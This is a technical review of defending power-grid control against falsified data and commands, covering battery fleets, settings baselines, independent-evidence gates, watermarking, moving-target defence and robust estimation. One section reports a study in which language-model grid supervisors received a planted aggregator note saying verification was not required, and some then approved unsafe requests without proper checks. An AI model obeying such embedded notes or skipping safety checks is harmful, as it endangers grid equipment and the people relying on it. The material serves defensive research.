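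More usefully, Narezzi points out that a few companies control these batteries. Some dispatch hundreds of megawatts from a single cloud platform, using the same login to trade electricity and control the batteries' output. Grid operators pay for batteries to switch from charging at full power to discharging at full power within a second, so an attack that causes the same swing can look like normal service. Narezzi suggests examining the timing of these swings. A battery that supports the grid counteracts changes in frequency, so operators should be suspicious if batteries at several sites on the same platform repeatedly reinforce those changes.

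Checking commands one at a time can miss an attack spread across many batteries. If a platform tells 400 British batteries of average size to discharge, each command can be within the battery's rating and its feeder's limit, but together the batteries would discharge about 1,900 MW. Only the platform or the grid operator can check the total.

American regulators have begun to address the combined effect of small sites. After audits in the 2025 fiscal year, FERC's staff advised utilities to consider DERs when rating a control centre's potential impact, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Staff Audit Report Identifies CIP Standard Compliance Risks in FY2025* (2025). In a March 2026 rule document, FERC (2026) describes a revised CIP standard to protect systems that NERC rates as low-impact against coordinated attacks on many of them. The standard adds controls to authenticate remote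 users, protect their login details in transit and detect malicious communications. These controls make a credential harder to steal or misuse unnoticed, but do not check whether an authorised command makes sense.

### Keeping stored settings correct

The worst result in Rafy's tests came from incorrect line rating settings. A gate cannot detect an error in the limits it uses to check everything else, so a utility has to verify its settings separately.

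Signing protects settings and firmware on their way to a device, because the device checks each file's signature before installing it. CISA's guidance lists firmware uploads among the first things to secure, according to Help Net Security. The check has to be switched on, and at the Polish wind and solar farms it was not. A genuine old release could also pass the check, because its signature stays valid. The attackers in Lviv installed older firmware that lacked monitoring functions. The device should therefore refuse version numbers lower than its current one unless someone specifically authorises the change.

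A *known-good baseline* is an approved copy of the settings, kept where an intruder on the control network cannot alter it. Software can regularly compare each device's settings with its baseline, or compare short digital fingerprints of the two. If someone changes feeder A's limit from 45 to 54 MW, the next comparison will show it. The comparison will not catch the error if the engineer typed 54 in the first place, because the baseline will also contain 54. It is also unreliable if the device reports its own settings and an attacker has replaced its firmware, because the false firmware can report the approved values.

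A baseline covers only the equipment the utility knows it has. A 2026 government guide to securing industrial equipment, also on the IC3 website, lists a complete inventory among its priorities. The 2025 buyers' guide recommends products that let authorised users restore the original configuration. Staff should save the altered settings and logs before restoring it, since a reset can erase evidence of an attack.

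A utility can also require two people to make important changes. One engineer proposes the new limit, and a second approves it from a separate account after checking the cable's data sheet. This catches many typing errors, and one stolen password is no longer enough to change the limit. It adds little protection if the second engineer approves whatever appears on the screen, or if both work on a computer that the attacker controls.

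The record of who approved what also needs protection, and TwinGridShield's log offers one method. Each entry $r_t$ receives a fingerprint

$$h_t = H(h_{t-1}, r_t),$$

where $H$ is a function whose output changes unpredictably with any change in its input. Because each fingerprint depends on the one before, altering an old entry changes all the later ones. An attacker who controls the log could recompute them, so the utility has to keep copies of some fingerprints elsewhere.

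Operators can sometimes test a setting by comparing it with how the equipment behaves. Many solar inverters can reduce their maximum output when the local voltage gets too high. In the version that Blakely used, a plant may produce full power up to 1.05 pu, and its limit then falls in a straight line to zero at 1.09 pu. Between those voltages, the permitted share of full output is

$$\frac{1.09 - V}{0.04}.$$

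At 1.07 pu, the limit is 50%. If the utility's records list this function as on, but the plant stays at 80% of its full output at 1.07 pu, then the records, the settings or the readings are wrong. An output of 30% would not show whether the function is on, since clouds could be the reason. This test also can't find a fault until the equipment has begun to operate incorrectly.

Weiss describes a similar comparison at a metals refinery. The operators' displays showed normal performance, but signals taken directly from the sensor wires revealed misconfigured valves, failed sensors and malfunctioning pumps. The refinery was trying to improve reliability, not looking for an intruder.

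Feeder A's 45 MW limit is harder to test this way because, at a flow of 40 MW, the meters show the same values whether the cable can safely carry 45 MW or only 36 MW. An engineer would have to check the manufacturer's data or measure the cable's temperature under a known load. Any test based on behaviour also depends on true readings. An attacker who reports the solar plant's output as 50% at 1.07 pu can make a disabled voltage limit appear to work.

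## Checking inputs against evidence the attacker does not control

An action gate can stop a dangerous battery command only if it has the true flow on feeder A. On the hot afternoon, the AI supervisor adds 5 MW of charging to the false reading of 40 MW, gets 45 MW, and proposes the command. If the gate uses the same state estimate, it gets the same total and approves, so its approval doesn't show that the command is safe.

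### Shared and independent evidence

Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, in which one fault defeats several protections at once. Suppose the supervisor and the gate each err in 1% of decisions. If their errors are unrelated, both err in 0.01% of decisions. But if their errors come from the same false readings, both err in 1% of decisions, and the gate adds no protection. Writing the gate's software separately does not solve this, and may not even stop ordinary programming errors from making both fail together. Xia cites a 1986 experiment in which independently developed versions of a program failed together more often than they would have if their errors were unrelated.

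The *provenance* of a piece of evidence is the list of channels and records on which it depends. For the reading on feeder A, the list includes the meter, the local controller, the SCADA link and the record showing which cable the meter is on. If an attack or a mistake has corrupted a set of channels $C$ and a set of records $R$, then evidence $e$ with provenance $\pi(e)$ is independent of that corruption when

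$$\pi(e) \cap (C \cup R) = \varnothing.$$

Whether evidence is independent therefore depends on what has gone wrong. Xia found that when the utility's records are wrong but nobody is attacking, telemetry from solar plants is accurate and reading it again is nearly as informative as reading a smart meter, but a second reading is worthless if an attacker controls that telemetry. Smart meters in Xia's study report through a separate channel, so an attack on the solar vendors' cloud services does not affect them. But the operator uses the utility's records to assign both the meters and the solar plants to phases, so a mistake in those records can corrupt both the network model and the interpretation of the meter readings.

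### Recomputing the result from smart meters

Xia tested how much independent evidence improves a gate's decisions about whether solar plants may export more power. Exporting more raises the local voltage, which must stay at or below 1.05 pu. The simulated grid had 123 buses and 26 solar systems with a combined capacity of 8.13 MW. Xia gave the operator's network model no access to the true grid and judged each decision by its effect on that grid. Rafy's main test of TwinGridShield had used the same model to make decisions and to judge them.

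The 1,654 requests were deliberately difficult. Safe ones would have taken the highest true voltage to between 1.04 and 1.0495 pu, and unsafe ones to between 1.0505 and 1.065 pu. In the main attack, the attacker controlled all the solar telemetry and knew the operator's model and measurements, but could not alter SCADA or the smart meters. The attacker chose false readings that brought the predicted voltage under the limit while disturbing the residuals as little as possible. In the median case, the largest change to any reported solar voltage was 0.53%. The chi-square statistic rose by 0.9, but a rise of about 30 was needed to trigger an alarm.

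| Gate | Unsafe requests approved under attack | Safe requests rejected with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Network model with bad-data tests | 95% | 3% |
| Same, with the voltage limit lowered by 0.5% | 71% | 51% |
| Same, with the voltage limit lowered by 1% | 22% | 100% |
| Reads four solar voltages again and tests them against the estimate | 94% | 3% |
| Tests four smart meters against the estimate | 58% | 4% |
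| Recomputes the result from four smart meters | 3% | 21% |
| Recomputes the result and makes a small trial step | 3% | 22% |

With no attack, the model-based gate would have rejected 99% of these unsafe requests. Its bad-data tests were more useful against an attacker who controlled only the requesting aggregator's telemetry, cutting unsafe approvals from 97% to 39%. Lowering the voltage limit was a poor substitute for better evidence, because an attacker who knows the new limit can aim just below it.

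The same four smart meters gave very different results depending on how the gate used them. Suppose a meter correctly reads 1.044 pu, the falsified estimate is 1.038 pu, and the request will raise the voltage by 0.010 pu. A consistency test raises no alarm, because the 0.006 pu gap between the reading and the estimate is less than twice the meter's typical error. The gate then adds the rise to the false estimate, gets 1.048 pu and approves the request.

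Xia's better gate adds the rise to the meter reading instead. It gets 1.054 pu and rejects the request. For each chosen meter $j$, it requires

$$y_j + \Delta\hat v_j \le V_{\max} + \tau,$$

where $y_j$ is the meter reading, $\Delta\hat v_j$ is the rise that the network model predicts, $V_{\max}$ is 1.05 pu and $\tau$ is an optional tolerance, here zero. The estimated voltage does not appear. If the meter's error is $e_j$ and the model's error in predicting the rise is at most $\eta_j$, then an approved request leaves the true voltage at that point no higher than

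$$V_{\max} + \tau - e_j + \eta_j.$$

If a meter reads 0.003 pu too low and a model underestimates the rise by 0.001 pu, the voltage could reach 1.054 pu. To push it higher at that point, the attacker would have to change the meter reading or make the prediction worse.

The gate also rejected about a fifth of the safe requests, mostly those closest to the limit. It rejected 56% of safe requests that would have ended within 0.25% of the limit, but only 1% of those that would have ended between 0.75% and 1% below it. An operator could therefore reserve the meter check for requests predicted to end close to the limit. Adding meters blocks more unsafe requests but also rejects more safe ones, because each extra meter is another chance for a random error to push a reading past the limit. With the trial step included, going from one meter to sixteen reduced the share of unsafe requests let through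 from 19% to 0.2% but raised false rejections from 11% to 37%.

### Choosing the meters and testing the response

The bound covers only the points that the gate measures, so the choice of meters matters. Xia's gate ranks meters by how much the request should raise the voltage at each one, which depends much less on the falsified estimate than the predicted voltage does. If the gate instead reads the meters with the highest predicted voltage, an attacker can keep it from checking the most dangerous point by lowering the estimate there. Ranking by predicted voltage increased unsafe approvals from 3.2% to 15%.

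The trial step addresses a different weakness, wrong records in the network model. The gate first allows half or a quarter of the requested change, then compares the observed voltage rise at each meter with the predicted rise. It allows half only if the voltage would stay safely under the limit even with a rise 1.5 times the predicted one. A constant meter error, such as reading 0.003 pu too high, cancels because it is the same before and after the step. The trial step alone did not protect against false telemetry. Unsafe approvals stayed at 94% because false telemetry hides the starting voltage but barely changes the predicted rise.

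It helped most when the utility's records listed a single-phase solar unit on the wrong phase, so the model predicted the voltage rise in the wrong place. The table shows the share of unsafe requests approved under four kinds of record or setting error.

| Error | Model with bad-data tests | Recomputed from meters | Trial step only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar unit recorded on the wrong phase | 42% | 28% | 21% | 12% |
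| Line impedance 60% higher than recorded | 24% | 12% | 23% | 10% |
| Automatic voltage correction off, recorded as on | 12% | 3% | 12% | 3% |
| Voltage regulator's position misreported | 14% | 1% | 14% | 1% |

Phase errors remained hard to detect because the gate could often allow only the quarter step. With a step that small, the difference between the predicted and observed rise was too close to the meters' noise to stand out. A larger step would make the errors easier to detect but could itself break the voltage limit.

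Gross errors had the opposite effect. When the records showed the wrong switch positions, the bad-data tests stopped every unsafe request, but they also stopped every safe one until somebody corrected the records. That is the right response to incorrect records, though it can delay an operator who is waiting to release solar power.

### Letting good evidence overrule bad evidence

In Xia's comparison, checking requests directly against smart-meter readings let through fewer unsafe requests than feeding the readings into the utility's state estimator, which is designed to combine measurements. Both methods used the same four readings and were tuned on half of the cases to reject 10% of safe requests. On the other half, the direct check approved 8.4% of unsafe requests and the estimator approved 31.9%. Both rejected more safe requests than planned, about 15–18%.

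The estimator did worse because it combined the meters with false telemetry of similar accuracy and much greater leverage. The four readings removed a median of only 16% of the false shift at the points they measured. Even with sixteen meters, the estimator approved about as many unsafe requests as the direct check did with one. Giving the suspect telemetry less weight closed most of the gap, but the operator had to know in advance which channel to suspect. But when only one aggregator's telemetry was false, the down-weighted estimator approved 8.1 percentage points fewer unsafe requests than the direct check, because plenty of unfalsified data remained.

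The direct check's advantage also depended on meter accuracy. With a fixed error of 0.1% per meter, both methods approved under 1% of unsafe requests. With an error of 0.5%, the direct check approved 25% and the estimator approved 66%.

Xia then let the attacker adapt to each gate, knowing its rules and which meters it would read but not what the readings would be. This test exposed a flaw in the direct check, whose predicted rise still depended partly on the solar plants' reported output. The attacker exploited that dependence to get 87% of unsafe requests past the full gate and 98% past the estimator. Xia removed the dependence by calculating the rise from the export limits set by the operator. This barely changed predictions on clean data.

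After the correction, the adapted attacks got 20% of unsafe requests past the direct check with its trial step, and 78% past the estimator. Of the requests that would have exceeded the limit by more than 0.5%, they got 1.7% past the direct check and 43% past the estimator. The 3% in the first table therefore applies to attacks not designed for this gate, and 20% is the better figure for attacks that are. The 20% may still be too low, since Xia's attacker picked from 18 candidate attacks per case and a real attacker could try others. Xia had also predicted that at least 90% of the adapted attacks would move the predicted rise by no more than 0.2%, but only 71% stayed within that range.

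The study used one simulated grid and calculated only steady conditions. All the near-limit requests arose downstream of a single voltage regulator. The simulation also left out the minutes it takes to read smart meters on demand. Because of this delay, the method suits decisions such as releasing solar output better than fast voltage control. The method also depends on the attacker being unable to reach the smart meters. A utility whose metering system shares passwords or servers with its solar telemetry would not get these results.

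### Language-model agents that can check for themselves

An AI supervisor could also look for independent evidence without a gate requiring it to. Xia gave three Claude language models, Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, tools for running the estimator, predicting an action's effect and reading smart meters. Each result carried a label showing its source. For comparison, a simple script accepted the estimate and approved any action that was safe according to the network model.

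The script approved every unsafe request under false telemetry. The agents, which Xia had expected to fail the same way, read the smart meters in 89–100% of episodes, and none of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests broke the voltage limit. They often approved only part of a request. Because of this caution, they released 68–76% of the solar power requested in safe cases, compared with 96% for the script with Xia's gate behind it.

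Checking became less reliable when the data included a short note from the aggregator saying that verification was not required. Haiku then approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the requesting plants and none where the model predicted the largest rise. Opus approved none. Writing the checking rules into the prompt did not clearly help when the phase records were wrong. Violations fell from 4 to 1 of 23 for Haiku, but rose from 1 to 4 for Sonnet and from 0 to 2 for Opus. Xia found the changes for Haiku and Sonnet too small to distinguish from chance.

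Xia also applied the gate to the decisions the agents had made without it. Across all three models, this removed seven violations and added none.

In another trial, Haiku and Sonnet could call the gate as a tool before submitting a decision. Haiku used it in 93% of episodes and Sonnet in all of them. Xia then required the gate's approval before any action. This raised Haiku's use of the gate to nearly 100% but did not reduce violations. Haiku had 10 of 164 with the voluntary check and 12 with the mandatory one, and Sonnet had 11 and 14. Nearly all the violations came from requests that the gate had wrongly approved, mostly because of phase errors. A script that never called the gate caused 72 violations in the voluntary version and none in the mandatory one, where it also released no power.

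A mandatory gate therefore protects against an agent that skips the check, which these agents seldom did. Skipping may be more common with other models, or when an attacker studies how the agent decides what to verify. Xia tested only one family of models, with 50 cases in each condition, and the attackers did not adapt to the agents.

### Adding a secret signal to the controls

A site with no second set of meters can still test the ones it has by making a small change that the attacker cannot predict, then looking for its effect in the readings. *Physical watermarking* does this continuously. The controller adds a small, secret random signal to a set-point, such as a battery's charging power. Genuine readings must show the effect of that signal, whereas a replayed Stuxnet-style recording would contain an old signal or none.

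Satchidanandan and Kumar (2016), in *Dynamic Watermarking*, worked out what such a test can guarantee. In their simplest case, a system changes according to

$$x_{t+1} = a x_t + b u_t + w_{t+1}, \qquad u_t = g_t + e_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the true value of what the sensor measures, $u_t$ is the control input, $w_t$ is random disturbance, $g_t$ is the normal control decision and $e_t$ is the secret signal. Without $e_t$, an attacker who knows the equation and the control rule could simulate the system, invent a plausible disturbance and report the result, and the controller could not tell the simulation from the real system.

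With the secret signal, the controller runs two tests on the reported values $z_t$. If they are true, then over a long period

$$\text{average of } (z_{t+1} - a z_t - b g_t - b e_t)^2 = \sigma_w^2,$$

$$\text{average of } (z_{t+1} - a z_t - b g_t)^2 = \sigma_w^2 + b^2\sigma_e^2,$$

where $\sigma_w^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ are the variances of the disturbance and the secret signal. Suppose $\sigma_w^2$ is 4 and the secret signal contributes 1, so that true readings give 4 and 5. A replay can pass the second test, because the recording contains an old secret signal of the right size. In the first test, the controller subtracts today's signal from data that contain a different one. Both signals then count as unexplained variation, and the result is 6 instead of 4. An attacker who simulates the system could invent a quieter disturbance, with variance 3, so that the first test gives 4. The second would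 then give 3 instead of 5.

Satchidanandan and Kumar proved that false readings can pass both tests indefinitely only if the distortion they add to the disturbance has an average power of zero. If $|a|<1$, so that past shocks fade, the reported values can then differ from the true ones only by errors whose average square is zero. This holds even if the attacker controls every sensor.

The condition on $a$ matters for feeder A, where $a$ is close to 1 because each load reading is mostly carried over from the one before. An attacker who subtracts 10 MW from live readings leaves the secret signal in place, since every change in the true flow still appears in the false one. The false readings violate the equation only once, when the subtraction begins, and the tests detect nothing after that. If $a$ were 0.9, the same offset would add an error of 1 MW at every step, and the tests would eventually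 detect it. Watermarking therefore works well against replays and invented data, but it is weak against a steady offset on a feeder whose load can settle at any level.

The secret signal also disturbs the equipment. For a controller that responds in proportion to the measured value, $g_t = f x_t$, the average squared deviation is

$$\frac{\sigma_w^2 + b^2 \sigma_e^2}{1-(a+bf)^2}.$$

With the numbers above it rises by a quarter, because the numerator goes from 4 to 5. A weaker signal reduces control performance less but takes longer to reveal an attack. *An On-line Design of Physical Watermarks* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to choose the signal that gives the best detection for a given loss of performance, and gives a procedure that converges on it when the operator doesn't know the system's parameters. *Sequential detection of Replay attacks* (2020) lists options with a smaller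 performance loss, including timestamping the data and adding the watermark only periodically.

The proof assumes that the attacker does not know the secret signal and has not taken over the device that adds it. Malware on the controller, like Stuxnet, could read the signal and add the right response to its false readings. *A Survey of Cybersecurity of Digital Manufacturing* (2020) notes that even when the method works, it only detects an attack. The operator still has to find out what the true readings are, and a broken sensor can fail the tests just as a compromised one does.

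### Changing the lines so that old knowledge fails

A consistent false-data attack $a = Hc$ needs the right $H$. On a transmission network, $H$ depends partly on each line's *reactance* $x$, which limits how much power flows for a given difference in voltage angle $\theta$ between its ends:

$$F = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x}.$$

Some power lines carry devices that can change the line's reactance on command. Operators install these devices to steer power flows, but can also use them for *moving-target defence*. *Survey of Moving Target Defense in Power Grids* (Lakshminarayana, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as controlled changes to the grid or its SCADA network that put an attacker's knowledge out of date.

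When the operator changes $H$ to $H'$, an attack built from the old $H$ adds

$$(I - \Gamma')Hc, \qquad \Gamma' = H'(H'^{\mathsf T} W H')^{-1} H'^{\mathsf T} W,$$

to the residuals. This is zero if the false readings also happen to fit the new network, that is, if $Hc = H'c'$ for some $c'$. Lakshminarayana and Yau (2018), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids*, show how easily that can happen on a network with four buses and four lines. One of their attacks shifts the angle at bus 4. A 20% change to either line that meets bus 4 gives a residual of about 2.8, but a change to either of the other lines leaves it at zero. A second attack shifts buses 2, 3 and 4 together, and only changes to the lines at bus 1 reveal it. Each of the four changes therefore misses one of the attacks, and the operator does not know which attack to expect.

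Lakshminarayana and Yau then simulated a 14-bus network with adjustable devices on six lines. They tried 500 random changes that each kept the operating cost within 2% of the minimum. Fewer than 10% of these changes made at least 90% of attacks detectable with a probability of 0.9. Carefully chosen changes did much better, and the strongest made 97% of attacks detectable with a probability above 0.95.

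Those tests used random attacks, which make the defence look stronger than it is. The 14-bus network has 20 lines and 13 unknown angles, so the flows that fit the old network and those that fit the new one must overlap in at least $13 + 13 - 20 = 6$ independent directions. Some attacks would therefore stay hidden after any single change. An attacker who doesn't know the new settings cannot easily find most of them, but an attack that affects only lines without adjustable devices still works.

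Better detection costs money because it moves the grid away from its cheapest operating point. At 6 p.m. in the simulation, the extra operating cost was 0.96% when 80% of attacks were detected with a probability of 0.9, and 2.31% when 90% were. The extra cost was higher when the grid was busy. Lakshminarayana and Yau compare this to an insurance premium, and cite earlier work in which a successful attack raised operating costs by up to 28%. Some changes are cheap. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) cites nearly 10,000 combinations on a 14-bus network that kept power losses within 1%, but the random trials suggest that most cheap changes would be poor at detecting attacks. The hardware also sets a limit, since the devices can typically change a line's reactance by at most 20–50%, according to *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection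 Attacks in Power Grids* (2021).

The operator has to keep changing $H$, because an attacker who can still read the measurements can learn the new one. Lakshminarayana and Yau suggest hourly changes, based on research in which an attacker needed 500 to 1,000 varied readings. At one reading every 5 to 10 seconds, collecting that many would take between about 40 minutes and three hours. The low end is under an hour, but real readings resemble one another, so learning would normally take longer.

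This defence would not help with the flow meters on feeders A and B. Their $H$ contains only ones and zeros, which depend on how the cables connect, not on their reactance. The defence needs loops, where power can take more than one path and the reactances determine how it divides. Many local grids have no closed loops in normal operation, so changing a cable's reactance there does not change how much power its customers draw through it.

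### Physical laws as a check

Blakely and colleagues tested readings against physical laws on a heat exchanger in Argonne's sodium loop, where hot sodium on its way to a purifier warms the cooler sodium coming back. Their check uses the log mean temperature difference, an average of the temperature gap between the two streams:

$$\Delta T = \frac{\Delta T_1 - \Delta T_2}{\ln(\Delta T_1/\Delta T_2)}, \qquad \Delta T_1 = T_{h,\text{in}} - T_{c,\text{out}}, \quad \Delta T_2 = T_{h,\text{out}} - T_{c,\text{in}}.$$

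Here $h$ and $c$ mark the hot and cold streams. When the Argonne team added 5°C and some noise to one temperature reading, the check detected the change. When they made two readings drift together, the result barely changed because the formula contains only differences. For example, adding 5°C to both $T_{h,\text{out}}$ and $T_{c,\text{in}}$ leaves $\Delta T_2$ unchanged.

Blakely and colleagues expect other physical relations to expose the double falsification. They also use nearby readings and conservation laws to estimate unmeasured quantities, such as the flow in a branch pipe, and call these estimates virtual sensors. Virtual sensors allow more quantities to be checked, but they are not independent of the readings used to calculate them. An attacker who controls those readings also controls the virtual sensor.

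In both tests, the team noticed another sign of an attack: a pipe heater stayed on even though the reported temperature was above its set-point. This suggested an attack because a controller misled by a faulty sensor would have switched the heater off. But the researchers had added the false values to recorded data, so the heater's real controller never received them. If a live attack fed the same false temperature to the controller and the monitoring software, the heater would switch off and its state would match the false reading. Comparing the heater's state with the reported temperature is still useful against an attacker who alters only the copy of the data that reaches the control room.

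### Sensors on a separate path

*Out-of-band* sensors send their readings by a route that shares nothing with the suspect channel. On transmission grids, these can be phasor measurement units, which measure voltage angles directly. Lakshminarayana and Yau note that independently verifying the right subset of angles makes the hidden attack $a = Hc$ impossible, but that the units are expensive. A separate data link does not guarantee independence, because phasor units usually take their timing from satellite signals, and two units may rely on the same one.

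A cheaper sensor can be enough if it only has to catch large errors. A thermometer on feeder A's cable, with its own radio link and a display that the main control system cannot alter, would measure the current indirectly, through the heat it produces. Because heating grows with the square of the flow, a cable that settles at 32°C above the surrounding soil at 40 MW will settle at about 50°C above it at 50 MW. A thermometer that is off by a few degrees would still show that difference. A buried cable can take many hours to warm up, however, so the thermometer might reveal an overload that lasts all day but miss one that lasts twenty minutes.

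## Bounding how far any one input can move a decision

A large battery may have three gauges that each estimate how full it is. Suppose they read 62%, 60% and 90% when the true charge is 61%. The bad gauge raises their mean to 70.7%, almost ten points too high. Their median, the middle value, is 62%, and it would still be 62% if the third gauge read 100%. An AI supervisor that plans the evening from the median gets a usable number without working out which gauge is wrong.

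The median fails once two of the three gauges report the same false value. If they read 62%, 90% and 90%, the median is 90%, and the accurate gauge looks faulty.

### Trimming and clipping

A *trimmed mean* sorts the readings, discards the $k$ highest and the $k$ lowest, and averages the rest. Suppose seven gauges read 59, 60, 61, 61, 62, 90 and 90. Their ordinary mean is 69. Discarding one reading from each end still leaves a 90 in the average and gives 66.8, while discarding two from each end gives 61.3. The trimmed mean usually has less random error than the median because it uses more of the good readings, but whoever sets $k$ has to guess how many readings could be bad.

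The Swiss statistician Peter Huber proposed an alternative in 1964 that keeps every reading but limits how hard each one can pull. For readings $x_i$ with typical error $\sigma$, it finds the value $m$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \rho\!\left(\frac{x_i - m}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \rho(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac12 u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le k,\\ k|u| - \tfrac12 k^2 & \text{if } |u| > k. \end{cases}$$

Close to the estimate, this is ordinary least squares. Further out, the penalty grows in a straight line, so a reading's pull stops increasing once it is $k$ typical errors away. With $\sigma = 2$ points and $k = 1.5$, no gauge can pull harder than one that is 3 points from the estimate. For readings of 62, 60 and 90, the pulls balance when

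$$(62 - m) + (60 - m) + 3 = 0,$$

which gives 62.5%. The answer is the same if the false gauge reads 100%. If two gauges read 90%, however, Huber's estimate is 88.5%, so it fails in the same situation as the median.

A state estimator can use Huber's function instead of squared residuals, but this does not solve the problem of leverage. When a load forecast replaces the substation meter, a false 10 MW change on feeder A leaves no residual large enough to clip, so Huber's method gives the same wrong answer as least squares.

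### The half-of-sensors limit

No method of combining readings can recover the truth against every attack once an attacker controls half the sensors. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, proved this for a system whose state and readings follow

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t + a_t.$$

Here $A$ describes how the state evolves, $C$ describes what the sensors measure, and $a_t$ contains the attacker's changes to the readings, which are zero for every uncompromised sensor. The attacker controls the same $s$ sensors throughout but can make them report any value.

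For example, if two of four gauges read 61% and the other two read 90%, either pair could be false. An attacker who controls two gauges can produce these readings whether the true value is 61% or 90%, so no algorithm can identify the false pair from the readings alone. With $p$ interchangeable sensors, the operator can therefore correct $s$ false ones only if $s < p/2$.

The same argument applies when sensors measure different things. Suppose two possible states differ by $z$. Only some sensors would give different readings in the two states, and if there are $2s$ or fewer of them, an attacker can falsify half and leave the operator with a tie. Correcting $s$ attacked sensors over $T$ time steps therefore requires

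$$\left|\bigcup_{t=0}^{T-1} \operatorname{supp}(C A^t z)\right| > 2s \quad \text{for every } z \neq 0,$$

where $\operatorname{supp}$ lists the sensors whose readings would differ. Using several time steps can help because some sensors respond late. A cable thermometer, for example, shows the effect of a heavy flow only after the cable has warmed up.

Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all choices of $A$ and $C$, the number of false readings that can be corrected reaches its maximum, just under half of the sensors. But a real grid's $A$ and $C$ are not chosen at random, and the number is lower wherever few sensors measure some part of the grid. The meters on feeder A, feeder B and the substation are an extreme case. If only feeder A's flow changes, only two of the three meters respond. The condition then requires $2 > 2s$, so the operator cannot correct even one false reading, whereas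 one can be corrected among three battery gauges. With two meters on each feeder and one at the substation, the operator could correct one false reading out of five. Adding a hundred meters to feeder B would not raise that number, because only three meters respond to changes in feeder A's flow.

Detecting an attack takes less redundancy than correcting it, as *Secure Safety Filter Design for Sampled-data Nonlinear Systems under Sensor Spoofing Attacks* (2025) explains. To detect $s$ false sensors, the operator must be able to work out the state after removing any $s$ sensors, and to correct them, after removing any $2s$. This is why the operator can tell from the three feeder meters that one reading is false but not which one. When correction is impossible, the operator can only narrow the state to a set of plausible ones.

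The theory depends on the attacker controlling only a few sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, points out that otherwise more sensors or longer recordings would not show which readings are true, because each extra reading may also be falsified by an unknown amount. The survey justifies the assumption by noting that sensors are spread over a wide area and attackers have limited resources. This is reasonable for meters that an attacker has to visit one at a time, but not for a thousand inverters that can all be controlled through one login.

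The survey also notes that verifying the condition takes combinatorial time. For a network with 55 measurements, checking directly that five attacks can be corrected means testing every way of removing ten measurements, about 29 billion combinations. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) describes systems with more redundancy, where it is enough to split the state into parts and take a majority vote on each.

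Faulty sensors are easier to handle than coordinated ones because their false readings seldom match. Suppose three of five gauges have failed and read 20%, 75% and 90%, while the two working gauges read 60% and 62%. Only the working pair nearly matches. An intruder controlling the other three could easily make their readings agree. *State Reconstruction Under Malicious Sensor Attacks* (2025) develops this idea for systems with less redundancy, where recovery still works unless the attacker can make enough false values agree. Noise gives an attacker slightly more room because it can hide small falsifications. *Secure State Estimation* (2015) extends the theory to noisy measurements and bounds the remaining error.

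### Trust weights

An operator who suspects a particular sensor can give its readings a lower *trust weight*, which sets how far each one can move an estimate. In weighted least squares, a reading with variance $\sigma^2$ has weight $1/\sigma^2$, so the simplest way to trust it less is to raise the variance assigned to it.

The operator can base the increase on a probability that the sensor is compromised, updated by Bayes' rule whenever a detector raises an alert. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2026), in *Safety-Aware Zero Trust Enforcement for IoT and Cyber-Physical Systems*, simulate alerts that detect a compromised device 90% of the time and wrongly flag an honest one 5% of the time. If 2% of devices are compromised, then out of 1,000 devices, 20 are compromised and produce 18 alerts, while the 980 honest ones produce 49. The probability that a device with an alert is compromised is therefore

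$$\frac{0.90 \times 0.02}{0.90 \times 0.02 + 0.05 \times 0.98} = \frac{18}{67} \approx 0.27.$$

A second alert raises the probability to 87% if it comes from fresh evidence. If the detector finds nothing the second time, the probability falls to about 4%. These numbers depend on the detector working as claimed. It may raise alerts no more often for consistent false readings, which many detectors miss, than for accurate ones, and an alert would then leave the probability at 2%.

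To turn the probability $p$ into a variance, suppose a compromised gauge is typically off by $b$ points. Its expected squared error is then

$$\sigma^2 + p\,b^2.$$

With $\sigma = 2$ and $b = 30$, a gauge that is 2% likely to be compromised has a variance of 22. After one alert the variance is about 246, and after two it is about 786. If all three battery gauges start with a 2% chance of being compromised, the weighted average of their readings of 62%, 60% and 90% is 70.7%, the same as the unweighted mean. One alert on the third gauge lowers the average to 62.2%, and a second lowers it to 61.4%.

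Unlike Huber's method, trust weights do not limit how far a false reading can move the estimate. After one alert, the third gauge still has about 4% of the total weight, so the estimate rises by 0.4 points for every 10 points added to its reading. A charge reading cannot exceed 100%, but a power reading has no such natural limit, so a supervisor that uses trust weights also needs to clip extreme values.

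Old readings should also count for less. If the load on a feeder typically changes by 1 MW in a minute, and the changes are independent from one minute to the next, the error variance of an old reading grows by 1 MW² each minute. A meter with a typical error of 0.5 MW has a variance of 0.25 MW² when its reading is fresh and 5.25 MW² after five minutes, so its weight falls by about 95%. An attacker can exploit this by blocking an accurate meter's messages while a falsified one keeps reporting. When a meter stops reporting, the operator should therefore treat this as a possible sign of attack as well as reducing the meter's weight.

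### Counting a hundred devices as one source

Suppose the grid's frequency has dropped from 60 Hz to about 59.8 Hz. A substation sensor reports 59.80 Hz and an independent monitor reports 59.81 Hz, but an attacker who controls a vendor's cloud service makes 100 solar inverters report 60.00 Hz. The median of all 102 readings is 60.00 Hz. If the supervisor first combines the inverters' readings into one, the three remaining readings are 59.80, 59.81 and 60.00 Hz, and their median is 59.81 Hz.

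The same result follows from the arithmetic of shared errors. If $n$ devices each have an independent error with variance $\sigma^2$, plus a common error with variance $\tau^2$, their average has variance

$$\tau^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The group's total weight should therefore never exceed $1/\tau^2$, however many devices it contains. To account for a compromised cloud service, $\tau^2$ must include the $p\,b^2$ term from above, where $p$ is now the probability that someone has compromised the whole channel.

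If the devices have weights $w_i$, the supervisor can apply a cap $W$ to everything in group $g$ by replacing each weight with

$$w_i \times \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{W}{\sum_{j \in g} w_j}\right).$$

The groups should reflect where inputs come from and which systems carry them. Two vendors that rent the same cloud platform may belong in one group, as may a wind farm and a power plant that share a mobile network. Some devices belong to several groups, and the supervisor then has to respect the cap on each group.

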